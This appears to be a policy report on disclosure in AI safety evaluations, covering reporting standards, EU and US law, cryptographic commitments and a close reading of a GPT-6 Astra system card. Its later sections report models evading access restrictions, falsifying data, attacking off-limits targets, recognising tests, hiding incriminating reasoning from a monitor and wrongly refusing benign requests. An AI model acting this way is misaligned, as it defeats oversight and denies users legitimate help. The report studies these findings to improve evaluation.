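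The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science presents these percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of tuning questions usually matters more. A developer with a small test might do better tuning on questions from another source and keeping all 33 for the result. Either way, a report should give the number of questions behind the final score, which may be much smaller than the size of the benchmark. It would also make sense to choose a classifier's threshold on separate data from that used for its reported results.

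### How the standards cover the five disclosures

The next table compares four of the standards. "Yes" means that testers should record or publish the information. Evaluation Cards is not in the table because it leaves every field optional.

| Disclosure | STREAM | Audit Cards | VERSIO-AI | The network's guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test population | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Number of cases | Yes | No | No | Partly |
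| Separate harmful and benign counts | No | No | No | No |
| Exact version | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Configuration, including safeguards | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Classifier threshold | No | No | No | No |
| Decision threshold | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Repeat triggers | No | Yes | No | No |

Some of the partial entries are judgement calls. STREAM covers the question format, the choice of a subset and the answer key, but does not specifically call for the test set's version or languages. The network wants evaluators to document what a benchmark contains and to choose a suitable number of questions, but does not expressly tell them to publish that number. VERSIO-AI calls for the number of times the testers ran each question, which differs from the number of questions. Audit Cards calls for an explanation of what different levels of performance indicate about the system, which could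 include a decision threshold but need not.

None of the four standards in the table covers separate benign counts or classifier thresholds, though STREAM covers decision thresholds in detail. Only one standard covers repeat triggers, and only one includes an unqualified request for the number of cases. The second gap is more surprising, because the number of cases is easy to report.

The two complete gaps, benign counts and classifier thresholds, probably have the same cause. Three of the four standards deal mainly with capability tests, where answers are scored right or wrong and there is no threshold to set. The fourth, Audit Cards, covers safeguard tests but leaves the measurements to other guides. The omissions are therefore only weak evidence that experts consider either item unimportant.

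### The European Union's AI Act and Code of Practice

Staufer and colleagues also examined 21 laws, company policies and other governance frameworks, and found that most gave little guidance on rigorous reporting. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes further than most, requiring developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. For models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the documentation must also include the evaluation results, the criteria and metrics, and the method for identifying limitations. The Act does not explicitly require developers to report the number of test cases or the exact model version tested.

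The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds much of the detail missing from the EU AI Act. The code is voluntary, but a developer that signs it can use it to show compliance with the Act. Other developers have to show compliance in another way.

Signatories write a model report for each model with systemic risk. The report includes:

- the versions of the model and how their safeguards and risks differ
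- how the developer ran and scored the evaluations, and how it drew out the model's abilities
- how the scores compare across versions and settings, and with people where that is relevant
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- why the developer considers the risks acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that argument would no longer hold

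The samples are an unusual requirement. They show a regulator what a test was like, which a summary can't do as well, but five of them reveal little about an error rate. The invented test has 40 errors in 2,000 requests, so five random requests would include an error only about 10% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵). The AI Office can ask for more samples.

The Code does not specifically require developers to report the number of test cases, although a full description of a test would normally include it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that an appendix to the Code does require evaluations to show internal validity (the result is not a product of mistakes in the method), external validity (the result carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility. It is hard to see how a developer could demonstrate internal validity without stating the sample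 size, or reproducibility without stating the system version.

The Code requires signatories to define their decision thresholds as measurable tiers of risk, based at least partly on a model's capabilities, in a separate document about their overall approach. It does not require them to report the score at which a classifier blocks a request or the number of benign requests the classifier blocks.

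The AI Office receives the full report, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The public may get only a summary of the results and safeguards, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. That summary could omit details the Code requires in the full report.

The Code is most specific about updates. A signatory must revise its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its argument that the risks are acceptable. Examples are:

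- one of the conditions that the developer listed in advance has occurred
- further training, new tools or more computing power per answer have materially changed the model
- people use the model in materially different ways, or other software incorporates it differently
- a serious incident or near miss has occurred
- new findings suggest that the old evaluation was materially inaccurate

If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when nothing relevant has changed. Each new edition has a version number, a date and a list of changes. The Code sets no numerical threshold for "material", so the developer first judges what qualifies, but the AI Office can compare that judgement with conditions the developer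 wrote down earlier.

### Two European tests of a modified system

Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a developer's duties for the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the computing power of the original training. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, the limit would be 10²⁵.

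This rule determines who is responsible for a modified model, but it would be a poor test of whether to repeat an evaluation. Changing a system prompt, switching off a filter or raising a threshold involves no training. The 25 steps of extra training that disrupted a probe in Shire and Kim's experiments were a tiny fraction of the training that produced the model. Under the guidelines, later training by the original developer is part of the same model's lifecycle, and the developer must keep its documentation up to date.

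The AI Act sets separate requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These do not yet apply, but once they do, developers will have to declare the system's accuracy and the relevant metrics in its instructions. Their technical files will have to include the system's version, the main characteristics of the test data, and dated and signed test reports. The Act does not specify which metrics to use, so a developer might declare only overall accuracy. A regulator could reasonably object that the relevant metrics for screening software are the false positive and false negative rates.

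A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the developer did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes that the developer described in advance do not count. This approach resembles the FDA's change control plans for medical software.

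### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, including later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The report gives the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They can put all this in a system card.

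None of these items requires the number of test cases, the exact model snapshot or a classifier's threshold. A list of supported languages also doesn't show which languages were tested. A report could list Korean as supported and be complete under these items even if all the harmful test requests were in English.

The large developers must also publish a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and how they decide that a model is "substantially modified" enough to need a new report. The law leaves each developer to write that second definition. The developer can suit the definition to its product, and would be easy to criticise if it ignored its own published rule. But it could choose a definition that few of its updates would meet, and two companies could treat the same change differently.

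New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025. As passed, it would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. In practice, these records would have included most of the five disclosures, but they would have been kept in the developer's files, not made public. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to California's law.

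The table shows how the EU Code and California's law would likely apply to four changes if the developer of the invented classifier used it to protect a model large enough to be covered by both. Both texts leave room for judgement.

| Change | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.90, and detection falls from 93% to 85% | Update, if the developer's safety argument relied on the higher rate | Probably no new report, because the model is the same |
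| A rebuilt classifier blocks 27 benign requests instead of 12, and detection rises to 95% | Probably no immediate update | Probably no new report |
| The main model gets internet access | Update before release, if the change is material | Depends on the developer's definition |
| The main model gets further training | Update before release, if the change is material | Depends on the developer's definition |

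The first row shows why it helps to write down conditions in advance. If the model report stated that the argument for release would fail below 90% detection, the developer could hardly call a fall to 85% immaterial. The developer could more easily make that claim if the report mentioned only "strong safeguards".

The second row follows from the purpose of both texts. Like Anthropic's policy, they are meant to prevent large-scale harm, so there is little reason for them to cover wrongful blocks. Customers have reason to care about wrongful blocks, but they would have to get the benign counts from the developer's voluntary reporting or from a contract.

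## What may be withheld, and how withheld details can be checked

Developers have good reasons to keep parts of a safety test secret. For example, a published question about biological weapons could help someone build a weapon. ISED recommends openness by default, with exceptions for datasets with dangerous content, insights from attacks on a model, and test sets that could leak into training data. Companies also want to protect commercial secrets and limit the work of reporting. UK AISI lists what evaluators should share as an open question among government institutes. Each of these reasons for secrecy justifies withholding some details, but seldom a count, a version identifier or an overall error rate.

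### Reasons for secrecy

The invented test's 400 harmful requests ask for practical help with chemical and biological weapons, and publishing them would give readers a list of useful questions. Publishing the result, "372 of 400 blocked", would not reveal those questions. For dangerous datasets, ISED suggests describing how the testers created and validated the cases, perhaps with synthetic examples. McCaslin and colleagues accept a redacted example. In their specimen, they black out the pathogen and about 600 words of laboratory steps but still report that the question is of average difficulty for the test. A description of the test population can also be hazardous if it is very specific, for example if it names an obscure pathogen that the testers consider promising, but "biological weapons, in English" is vague enough to publish.

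Contamination occurs when test questions end up in a model's training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of it in about half of 31 models. This is a good reason to withhold questions and answers, but not the number of questions, because disclosing that number doesn't cause contamination. Results for each question are riskier to disclose. Readers need them to recalculate a score, but a developer that has seen the questions could use them to choose which ones to work on. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the Virology Capabilities Test, reports only summary statistics for this reason.

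Developers may also fear that publishing a threshold would help attackers. Knowing that the threshold is 0.80 is of little use to someone who sees only whether the classifier blocks a request. An attacker with a copy of the classifier could use the number to look for wordings that score below it, but could also find the threshold by sending requests with known scores to the live product. Each well-chosen request halves the range where the threshold could lie, so seven would narrow it to less than 0.01 (1 ÷ 2⁷ = 0.008).

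A developer can withhold the threshold's value with little loss to readers, who mainly need the two error rates it produces. Raw scores reveal more, because attackers could compare the scores for ten wordings of one template and learn which changes help them evade the classifier. Error rates for narrow categories can be dangerous too. If a report revealed that the classifier caught only 30% of Korean requests, attackers would switch to Korean.

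Commercial secrecy covers model weights, training data and some prompting methods, but seldom version identifiers, which customers type into their own software. It also covers counts from live traffic, because they show how heavily a product is used. A developer could keep total traffic secret by reporting counts from a random sample instead. If its classifier flagged 50 of 100,000 sampled queries, the rate would be 0.05%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.038% to 0.066%.

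Finally, reporting takes staff time, often just before a release. Reuel and colleagues argue that filling in forms by hand duplicates work on system cards. This objection applies more to long checklists than to the five disclosures, because testers already know how many cases they ran, on which build and at what threshold. McCaslin and colleagues wrote example answers for their criteria and found that many needed only a few sentences.

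### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the details of biological safety tests by who should see them. The Forum is an association of AI developers, and the tiers reflect its members' early thinking after discussions with experts. An asterisk marks details that can move to another tier depending on the test's results.

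| Tier | Who sees the details | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Research question and scientific field; outline of the methods; participants' background; models tested\*; example tasks\*; method of analysis\*; main findings\*; methods and results for public benchmarks; limitations |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers and key vendors, for example | Full account of who might cause harm and how\*; detailed methods; detailed analysis of results\*; techniques for improving the model's performance\* |
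| Private | Those responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the developer and sometimes government agencies | Specific vulnerabilities\*; training data; private datasets |

The tiers do not cover the number of cases or a classifier's threshold. Case counts would fit best in the public tier, which includes accuracy scores and concerns about statistical power. The model's version belongs there too, unless naming it would point people to a serious weakness. Experts disagreed about whether to publish the techniques used to improve performance. Many wanted them public, and the Forum suggests developers could at least publish the hours they spent on them.

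Under these tiers, the weakness in Korean would stay private until the developer fixed it or a set period passed (the Forum's example is 12 months). Withholding the result for one category seems reasonable, as long as the overall detection rate still counts the Korean requests.

If a model crosses a danger threshold, the Forum would let researchers keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only something like an overall risk level. Some experts want more openness than usual when a developer claims that a model *lacks* a capability, because the details are then less dangerous and outsiders need to check the claim. Both positions are sensible, but together they mean that developers would report reassuring tests in more detail than alarming ones. Readers could treat missing detail as a warning, but only if developers applied these rules consistently and always published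 the risk level.

### Statements from an independent party

Under STREAM, a developer can omit details that are too sensitive to publish, give them to an independent party such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement (an attestation) in the model report. McCaslin and colleagues do not mark a report down for the omission if the developer confirms that it shared those specific details and the attestation addresses them.

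Such a statement can easily be too vague to help. A reviewer of the invented test might write either of these:

- "We reviewed the developer's evaluation and found it rigorous."
- "We received all 2,000 requests and reran them on build 1.4.2 at a threshold of 0.80. The classifier blocked 372 harmful and 12 benign requests. Our chemists checked 100 of the harmful requests and disagreed with three labels. We did not see the training data, so we cannot rule out overlap with the test."

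Only the longer version describes what the reviewer received, checked, found and could not check. It should also state whether the withheld details would change the conclusion, as SecureBio promises to do whenever it redacts something. SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information before publication, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings. If its access was too limited for a proper assessment, SecureBio says so in its public report.

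Rerunning a test is a better check than reading the developer's account of it. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark in their collection had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% about half the time. A reviewer who only read the documents would probably have missed these gaps, though different settings may explain many of them.

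A reviewer who depends on the developer has reasons to be lenient. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says outside assessment may confirm safety claims, add independence and supplement the developer's expertise. A dependent reviewer can still provide expertise, but readers should give less weight to that reviewer's confirmation of safety claims.

A reviewer can depend financially on the developer whose system it assesses. SecureBio accepts developers' money for some assessments. It discloses the funding and never lets payment depend on the results, but any paid reviewer may still hope for another contract. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund instead.

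A common fund would not guarantee evaluators access to models. According to Trask and colleagues, usually only evaluators with close relationships to a developer, such as its own employees, get copies of the most advanced models' weights. A critical reviewer could therefore lose access to the next model even if the fund kept paying. The statement should disclose who paid, who granted access and on what terms.

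### Committing to a test in advance

A cryptographic commitment lets a developer keep a test secret and prove later that it did not alter it. For the invented test, the steps would be:

1. Before the run, the developer puts the 2,000 labelled requests, the threshold and the analysis plan into one file. The plan states which rates it will calculate and how it will count timeouts.
2. It adds a salt, which is a long random string that it keeps secret.
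3. It calculates the file's hash and publishes it with a timestamp from an independent service.
4. It runs the test and publishes the results.
5. It gives the file, including the salt, to an auditor. The auditor recalculates the hash, compares it with the published one and checks that the developer followed the plan.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines the two properties this method needs. A commitment is "hiding" if the published string reveals nothing about the file, and "binding" if nobody can feasibly produce a different file that matches it. Hiding requires the salt. If the developer published an unsalted hash of the threshold alone, anyone could hash all 101 values from 0.00 to 1.00 and see which one matched.

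Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposed a related method for tests on dangerous topics: testers publish the questions but only hashes of the answers. Outsiders can then score a model without seeing the answer key. Because outsiders must be able to check answers, the testers can't add a secret salt to the hashes, so short or predictable answers can still be guessed.

Anthropic has used commitments for findings it could not yet publish. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, withheld most of the software vulnerabilities the model had found because over 99% were still unpatched. They published hashes of some of their reports and attack programs, and promised to release the documents within 135 days of notifying the affected parties. They acknowledge that a hash does not prove anything about the files' contents, since "they could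 be empty". They made the commitments after the model had found the vulnerabilities, so the hashes also cannot show how the team chose which findings to mention.

Even a hash committed before a test proves only that nobody altered the file afterwards, and it doesn't show that the test is sound. The auditor also needs the run's logs or a rerun to confirm that the developer used the committed file.

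### Checking a test set that stays secret

If an auditor may see only part of a private test set, a developer that chooses the part could leave out the worst items. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, propose a way to prevent this. The owner of the test set publishes a salted hash of every item and registers the list with several independent servers. A public source of random numbers, which neither side controls, then determines which items the owner must reveal. If the owner cannot produce a selected item, the auditor should count it as a failure. The list also makes the number of items public while their contents stay secret.

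If 20 of the invented test's 400 harmful requests had wrong labels, an auditor who saw a random 40 would have about an 88% chance of seeing at least one of the 20. With only one wrong label, the chance would be 10%. Random samples are therefore likely to expose widespread faults but often miss rare ones, and each new audit uses up more of the secret set. Karamuk and colleagues have tested the method only on local servers.

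Trask and colleagues describe a way to run a secret test on a secret model. The test and the model both go into a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose hardware encrypts everything in memory. The enclave produces a signed hash of the software it is running, which the developer and the evaluator each check before sending their data. The evaluator receives only overall results, and the developer never sees the questions. In a pilot, the researchers tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions from MLCommons, an industry and research consortium, and from Singapore's AI safety institute.

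The protection fails if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude. In the pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud service, so the evaluators had to trust that the chip manufacturers would not help Google read their questions. That still seems much less risky than sending Google the questions in plain text.

### Tests that developers leave out

None of these methods shows whether a developer ran other tests and did not report them. If the invented classifier really catches 93% of harmful requests, it has about a 7% chance of catching at least 95% of a fresh set of 400. A developer that committed to ten such sets and revealed only the one with the best result would have about an even chance of publishing 95% or more, and that result would still have a valid hash and timestamp. Something similar has happened with ordinary benchmarks. Trask and colleagues cite a study in which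 one leading AI company tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the top score.

The same trick works against random audits. If the owner of the test set with 20 wrong labels secretly registered five versions and showed the auditor only the one with the luckiest draw, the chance of escaping detection would rise from about 12% to 46%. Karamuk and colleagues counter this by having the auditor and the owner agree on a name for the audit beforehand. Each server accepts only one commitment under that name, and the auditor later asks the servers what they registered. An owner could still try out versions under other names, so somebody has to control who can register.

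*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes rules for auditing AI research agents. Auditors would fix the total allowed risk of a false result in advance, and every audit they started would use up part of it, even if they never finished. For example, a total of 5% split equally between ten planned audits would leave 0.5% for each, so a developer would gain little by repeating a test until it passed.

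Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they collect results, also limits which model they can choose to report. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tested 14 existing models, then registered its method on 25 March 2026 with a rule for which future models would qualify. The main test used Grok 4.20, the first model to qualify, and the paper labelled the results for five later models exploratory. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls preregistration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation" and reports that the choice of scoring method can create or reverse an apparent safety effect.

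Most of these precautions would be excessive for a small company that filters comments on a recipe site. ISED argues that disclosure should be proportionate to a system's potential impact and risk, which leaves more effort for the systems that could do the most harm. The objection is that developers usually judge the risk themselves, and discretion over what to disclose makes it easy to leave out bad results. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

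Letting developers decide how much detail to give about a test seems safer than letting them decide whether to mention it at all. A developer could list every formal safety test it started, with one line on each outcome, without revealing any test questions. Deciding which tests count as formal is harder, because developers run many informal trials while they build a system, and a list of all of them would be useless. The developer would have to designate the formal tests before seeing any results, because otherwise it could relabel a failed test as an informal trial.

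## What published safety reports disclose

Published reports often omit case counts and version numbers, though developers seldom need to keep these secret. Researchers have compared a few model reports closely with a reporting standard and checked thousands of benchmark results and academic papers for basic details.

### Three model reports from spring 2025

Reed and colleagues compared three model reports with STREAM, the standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. All three came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so the companies could not have followed it.

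For most of the tests, two analysts separately checked each criterion and noted which passages supported their judgement. The three authors then met to resolve disagreements, by majority vote in a few cases, and asked the companies for comments. Because time was short, only one analyst assessed the Gemini report before the meeting.

| Report | Benchmark | STREAM criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
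| OpenAI's o3 | ProtocolQA (finding errors in laboratory protocols) | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI's o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported benchmark | 11 of 23 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported benchmarks | 5 of 19 |

These scores count partly met criteria as fully met, so they are fairly generous.

The companies could have done much better by copying one another. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, and eight were met fully by at least one. For the Virology Capabilities Test, Google gave confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' scores but no intervals. Some gaps would have taken minutes to fill, for example by copying the number of questions from the paper that introduced the benchmark, as Reed and colleagues suggest.

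No report met the other seven criteria. None printed a sample question, fully described how the testers tried to get the model's best performance, or stated what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion.

Reed and colleagues deliberately chose reports that were among the most detailed of their time. Some other companies had published no report on their main model, or too little about these tests to compare, so reporting across the industry was probably worse. The scores are also 18 months old, and Reed and colleagues have the impression that reports have become more detailed over time.

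### Missing settings in benchmark results and papers

The Evaluation Cards project covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, with far more results but much less depth. Reuel and colleagues' 96.5% figure for missing settings depends partly on how their software searches for those settings.

The software takes its data on test runs from Every Eval Ever, a community database with a standard format. If a developer published a setting in a PDF but nobody entered it in the database, the software would presumably treat it as missing. The software also counts a record that lacks one setting the same as a record that lacks them all.

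The second problem may not matter much, because many records seem to be nearly empty. Where a developer and an outside party both reported results, the outsiders' records had 16.6% of the fields filled in and the developers' had 0.0%. But most of these records are not for safety tests, which companies may document more carefully.

Academic papers have similar gaps. Gringras and Salahshoor searched 112,303 records and found 18,574 papers that tested language models. Fewer than a fifth of the papers they could read in full gave the date of the test. Only 2.2% of the abstracts on reasoning models stated whether the reasoning mode was on.

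The missing dates make the audit's main result uncertain. Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far the tested models were behind the best model available on the day of the test, using an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But most papers didn't give the test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points. The estimated dates may be too late, or authors who state their dates may also tend to test newer models.

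### Capability tests in the GPT-6 Astra report

In 2025, Reed and colleagues noted that OpenAI used "indicative thresholds" internally and encouraged it to share them more publicly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, first published on 3 September 2026, gives a threshold for each of its four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, states how many questions each test had, and explains where each threshold came from. Most are based on how well human experts did.

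| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI concluded that Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds and treated it as having "High" biological capability. One of those three results, on the tacit knowledge test, depends on how the testers count refusals. Astra's unadjusted score is equivalent to 38 correct answers out of 60, which is below the threshold. Its adjusted score, which counts refusals as correct, is above the threshold at the equivalent of 54 out of 60. The difference implies that Astra refused about 16 questions. Leaving those out would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. OpenAI published both the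 unadjusted and adjusted scores, so readers can see the effect of the refusal rule.

Some details are still missing. Astra's score of 41.36% on ProtocolQA would be 44.7 correct answers out of 108. If each answer is marked right or wrong, the score must be an average over several runs, but OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs in its description of the test.

The same virology test shows why readers need the scoring rule as well as the score. SecureBio also tested Astra on it and reported 57.8%, leaving out the questions the model refused. Applying that rule to OpenAI's own results would give about 60%:

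55.78 ÷ (100 − 7.33) = 60.2%

The difference between OpenAI's two scores, 7.33, is the share of questions refused. The remaining gap of about two points could come from a different model version, different settings or chance.

A report also needs to explain what its margin of error measures. SecureBio's report on an OpenAI model it calls "Pre-Release Checkpoint 2" gives a virology score of 52.0% ± 0.3%, from at least ten runs. If the test had the same 322 questions, uncertainty from the choice of questions alone would be about ±5.5 points, so the ±0.3 can only reflect how much the score varies between runs on the same questions. Readers also can't tell from the label which released model the checkpoint became, if any.

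### Refusal tests without counts

OpenAI's reporting on whether Astra refuses the right requests is less complete. The next table gives its results for biology prompts, converted to percentages.

| Prompts | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe: answered safely | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use: answered safely | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Benign: not wrongly refused | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

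OpenAI reports results for harmful and benign prompts separately, which none of the four standards compared earlier requires. It also makes clear that the rates describe the model alone, without the monitors that run in the product. But it doesn't give the number of prompts for any row, either in the table or in the text around it.

If each model answered every prompt once and each answer either passed or failed, a rounded score of 99.8% requires at least 400 severe prompts, because one failure among fewer prompts would have lowered the score further. With about 400 prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed on 23 and Astra on one. That improvement is too large to be chance, and the same scores on a larger test would make this more certain.

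The difference in the benign row is much less certain. The row's three scores could come from a set of only 180 prompts, of which Sol wrongly refused two and Astra four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They could also come from 10,000 prompts, of which Sol wrongly refused 110 and Astra 220, which would be very strong evidence that Astra is stricter. OpenAI describes the change as a "slight regression", but readers need the denominator to judge whether wrongful refusals really doubled.

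SecureBio's BioTIER test, also in the card, adds a little evidence. SecureBio ran it on Astra with safeguards. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol. It also refused 4.7% of benign requests, compared with about 1% for Sol. The card omits the counts for this test too. Still, two different sets of prompts both suggest that Astra refuses more legitimate biology requests than Sol did, and it would be surprising if both results were due to chance.

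The rates for harmful requests in these two tests differ widely, 99.8% and 82.9%, even though the lower one includes the extra safeguards. The tests used different requests and different definitions of success. A model can respond safely without refusing, for example by giving only general information, and SecureBio has pointed out that the answers a model does give vary a lot in risk. Quoting either rate as "Astra's refusal rate for biology" would be misleading.

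The next table shows these two results alongside those of two other tests in the card. One test replayed past tasks from OpenAI's staff in Codex, its coding agent, to see how often Astra would overstep its instructions. In the other, UK AISI simulated difficult cybersecurity tests and counted attacks on targets outside the test.

| Disclosure | Biology refusals | BioTIER | Simulated coding work | Simulated cyber tests |
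|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test population | Partly: sources and three categories | Partly: harmful and benign biology requests | Yes: past staff tasks, with selection rules | Partly: kind of task and scope instructions |
| Counts | No, but rates for both classes | No, but rates for both classes | 34 flags in 54,218 tasks | Attacks in 60 of 499 runs |
| Exact version | Product name only | Product name only | Product name only | Product name only |
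| Configuration | Model without monitors | Model with safeguards | Codex harness with simulated tools | Simulated tools, no real network |
| Grading rule | Not given | Blocks, plus refusals identified by a jury of models | Severity levels, with examples | Examples of malicious actions |
| Repeat trigger | No | No | No | No |

In the two simulated tests, the attacks fell from 60 of 499 runs (12%) to 2 of 500 (0.4%) when UK AISI told the model more explicitly that the internet was off limits. These counts show that the wording of the instructions had a large effect but didn't remove the behaviour. The card gives no reason for the 499, though one run may have failed or produced no usable result.

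The card also gives counts for most results from other outside evaluators. Irregular, an AI security company, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges and Sol solved 34. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. With only 100 runs, Sol's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 46%, but even 27% is far above Astra's 0.17%.

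Tests that found nothing are the most poorly reported. Four private companies tried to jailbreak Astra, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. The card doesn't give the number of attempts or the hours spent, so a reader can't calculate an upper bound on the rate of such jailbreaks. OpenAI does report that part of its own automated testing used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours of computing on one A100 chip. It says this testing found new jailbreaks but doesn't say how many.

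### Results given as changes from an earlier model

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short summary it published with the card, describes Astra almost entirely by comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol. It calls Astra "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks, "better aligned" and "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios". It gives numbers for only one test result, that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in more than 54,000 coding tasks.

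Readers can't judge from a comparison alone whether the new rate is acceptable. In one test, the model was supposed to respect a warning or an access restriction it encountered. Sol tried to get around the restriction in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. This is a big improvement, but a company about to give Astra access to its files would want to know about the 19%. For two tests of dishonesty, the text of the card gives only ratios, fourfold and tenfold, and the rates appear only in charts. A tenfold fall could be from 50% to 5% or from 0.5% to 0.05%.

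The size of the improvement also depends on how the testers measure it. In OpenAI's own test of malicious instructions planted in material the model reads, the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, with 1,810 attacks and up to 15 attempts per scenario, the failure rate fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a factor of about three. Both results fit the description "significantly more robust to prompt injections".

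The choice of earlier model to compare against matters just as much. Astra wrongly refused 2.2% of benign biology prompts, double Sol's rate but only about a quarter of GPT-5.5's 8.3%. OpenAI reported all three rates. If it had reported only the change from Sol, readers would not know that Sol had been unusually permissive.

OpenAI explains that its main safety benchmarks contain cases that its existing models were not handling well, and warns that the error rates are therefore higher than in ordinary use. This selection can also make a newer model look safer by comparison. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 5% of requests, but on unrelated ones. If testers build a benchmark from the old model's failures, the old model will pass 0% of the cases and the new one about 95%, although the two are equally safe.

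The real bias is surely much smaller, since OpenAI drew on more than one model and similar models tend to fail on similar requests, but nobody can calculate its size from the scores. OpenAI handled this better in its jailbreak test, where it acknowledges that attackers designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. Half the prompts also came from an attacker that was not used in Astra's training. Testing both models on a fresh random sample of requests would avoid the problem, though it would take many more cases to find enough failures.

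Readers also can't link successive reports into a longer trend. OpenAI's comparison figures come from the latest versions of its earlier models, which may differ from the versions it tested at launch. OpenAI also warns that scores from older cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because policies, graders and test sets change.

### How solid is "half as many flags"?

The coding simulation is one of the best-reported results in the card. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks, kept each conversation as it was and had each model produce the next turn. Another AI model, the monitor, then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. It flagged Astra 34 times at level 3 or above (0.063%) and Sol 73 times (0.135%).

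A reader can calculate the uncertainty from those counts. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 30% to 69%, so "roughly half" is a fair summary. The absolute reduction is about seven flags per 10,000 tasks.

OpenAI also checked whether Astra behaved well because it recognised the test. Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks, and Sol's in 2.8%. After OpenAI removed every task in which either model had mentioned being evaluated, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags than Sol.

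It remains uncertain whether the monitor caught the same share of each model's misbehaviour. OpenAI says it identified misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, and it reports elsewhere in the card that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 42% of Astra's, the two models could have misbehaved equally often and still produced these counts.

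A difference that large seems unlikely in ordinary coding work, because most of OpenAI's evidence that Astra can hide its reasoning comes from tests in which researchers told it to. A smaller difference could still account for some of the improvement. The monitor's detection rate for each model on tasks like these would show how much.

### Versions, corrections and repeated tests

OpenAI's launch announcement did not make clear whether Astra had safeguards on in the test of off-limits targets. The card reports that the whole group of tests ran without them, so safeguards can't explain why Astra did better than Sol.

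Published safety reports are still weak at identifying the exact version tested. Apollo Research tested a "near-final, representative version" of Astra, and SecureBio tested pre-release checkpoints. Customers can't match these results to a dated version of the model.

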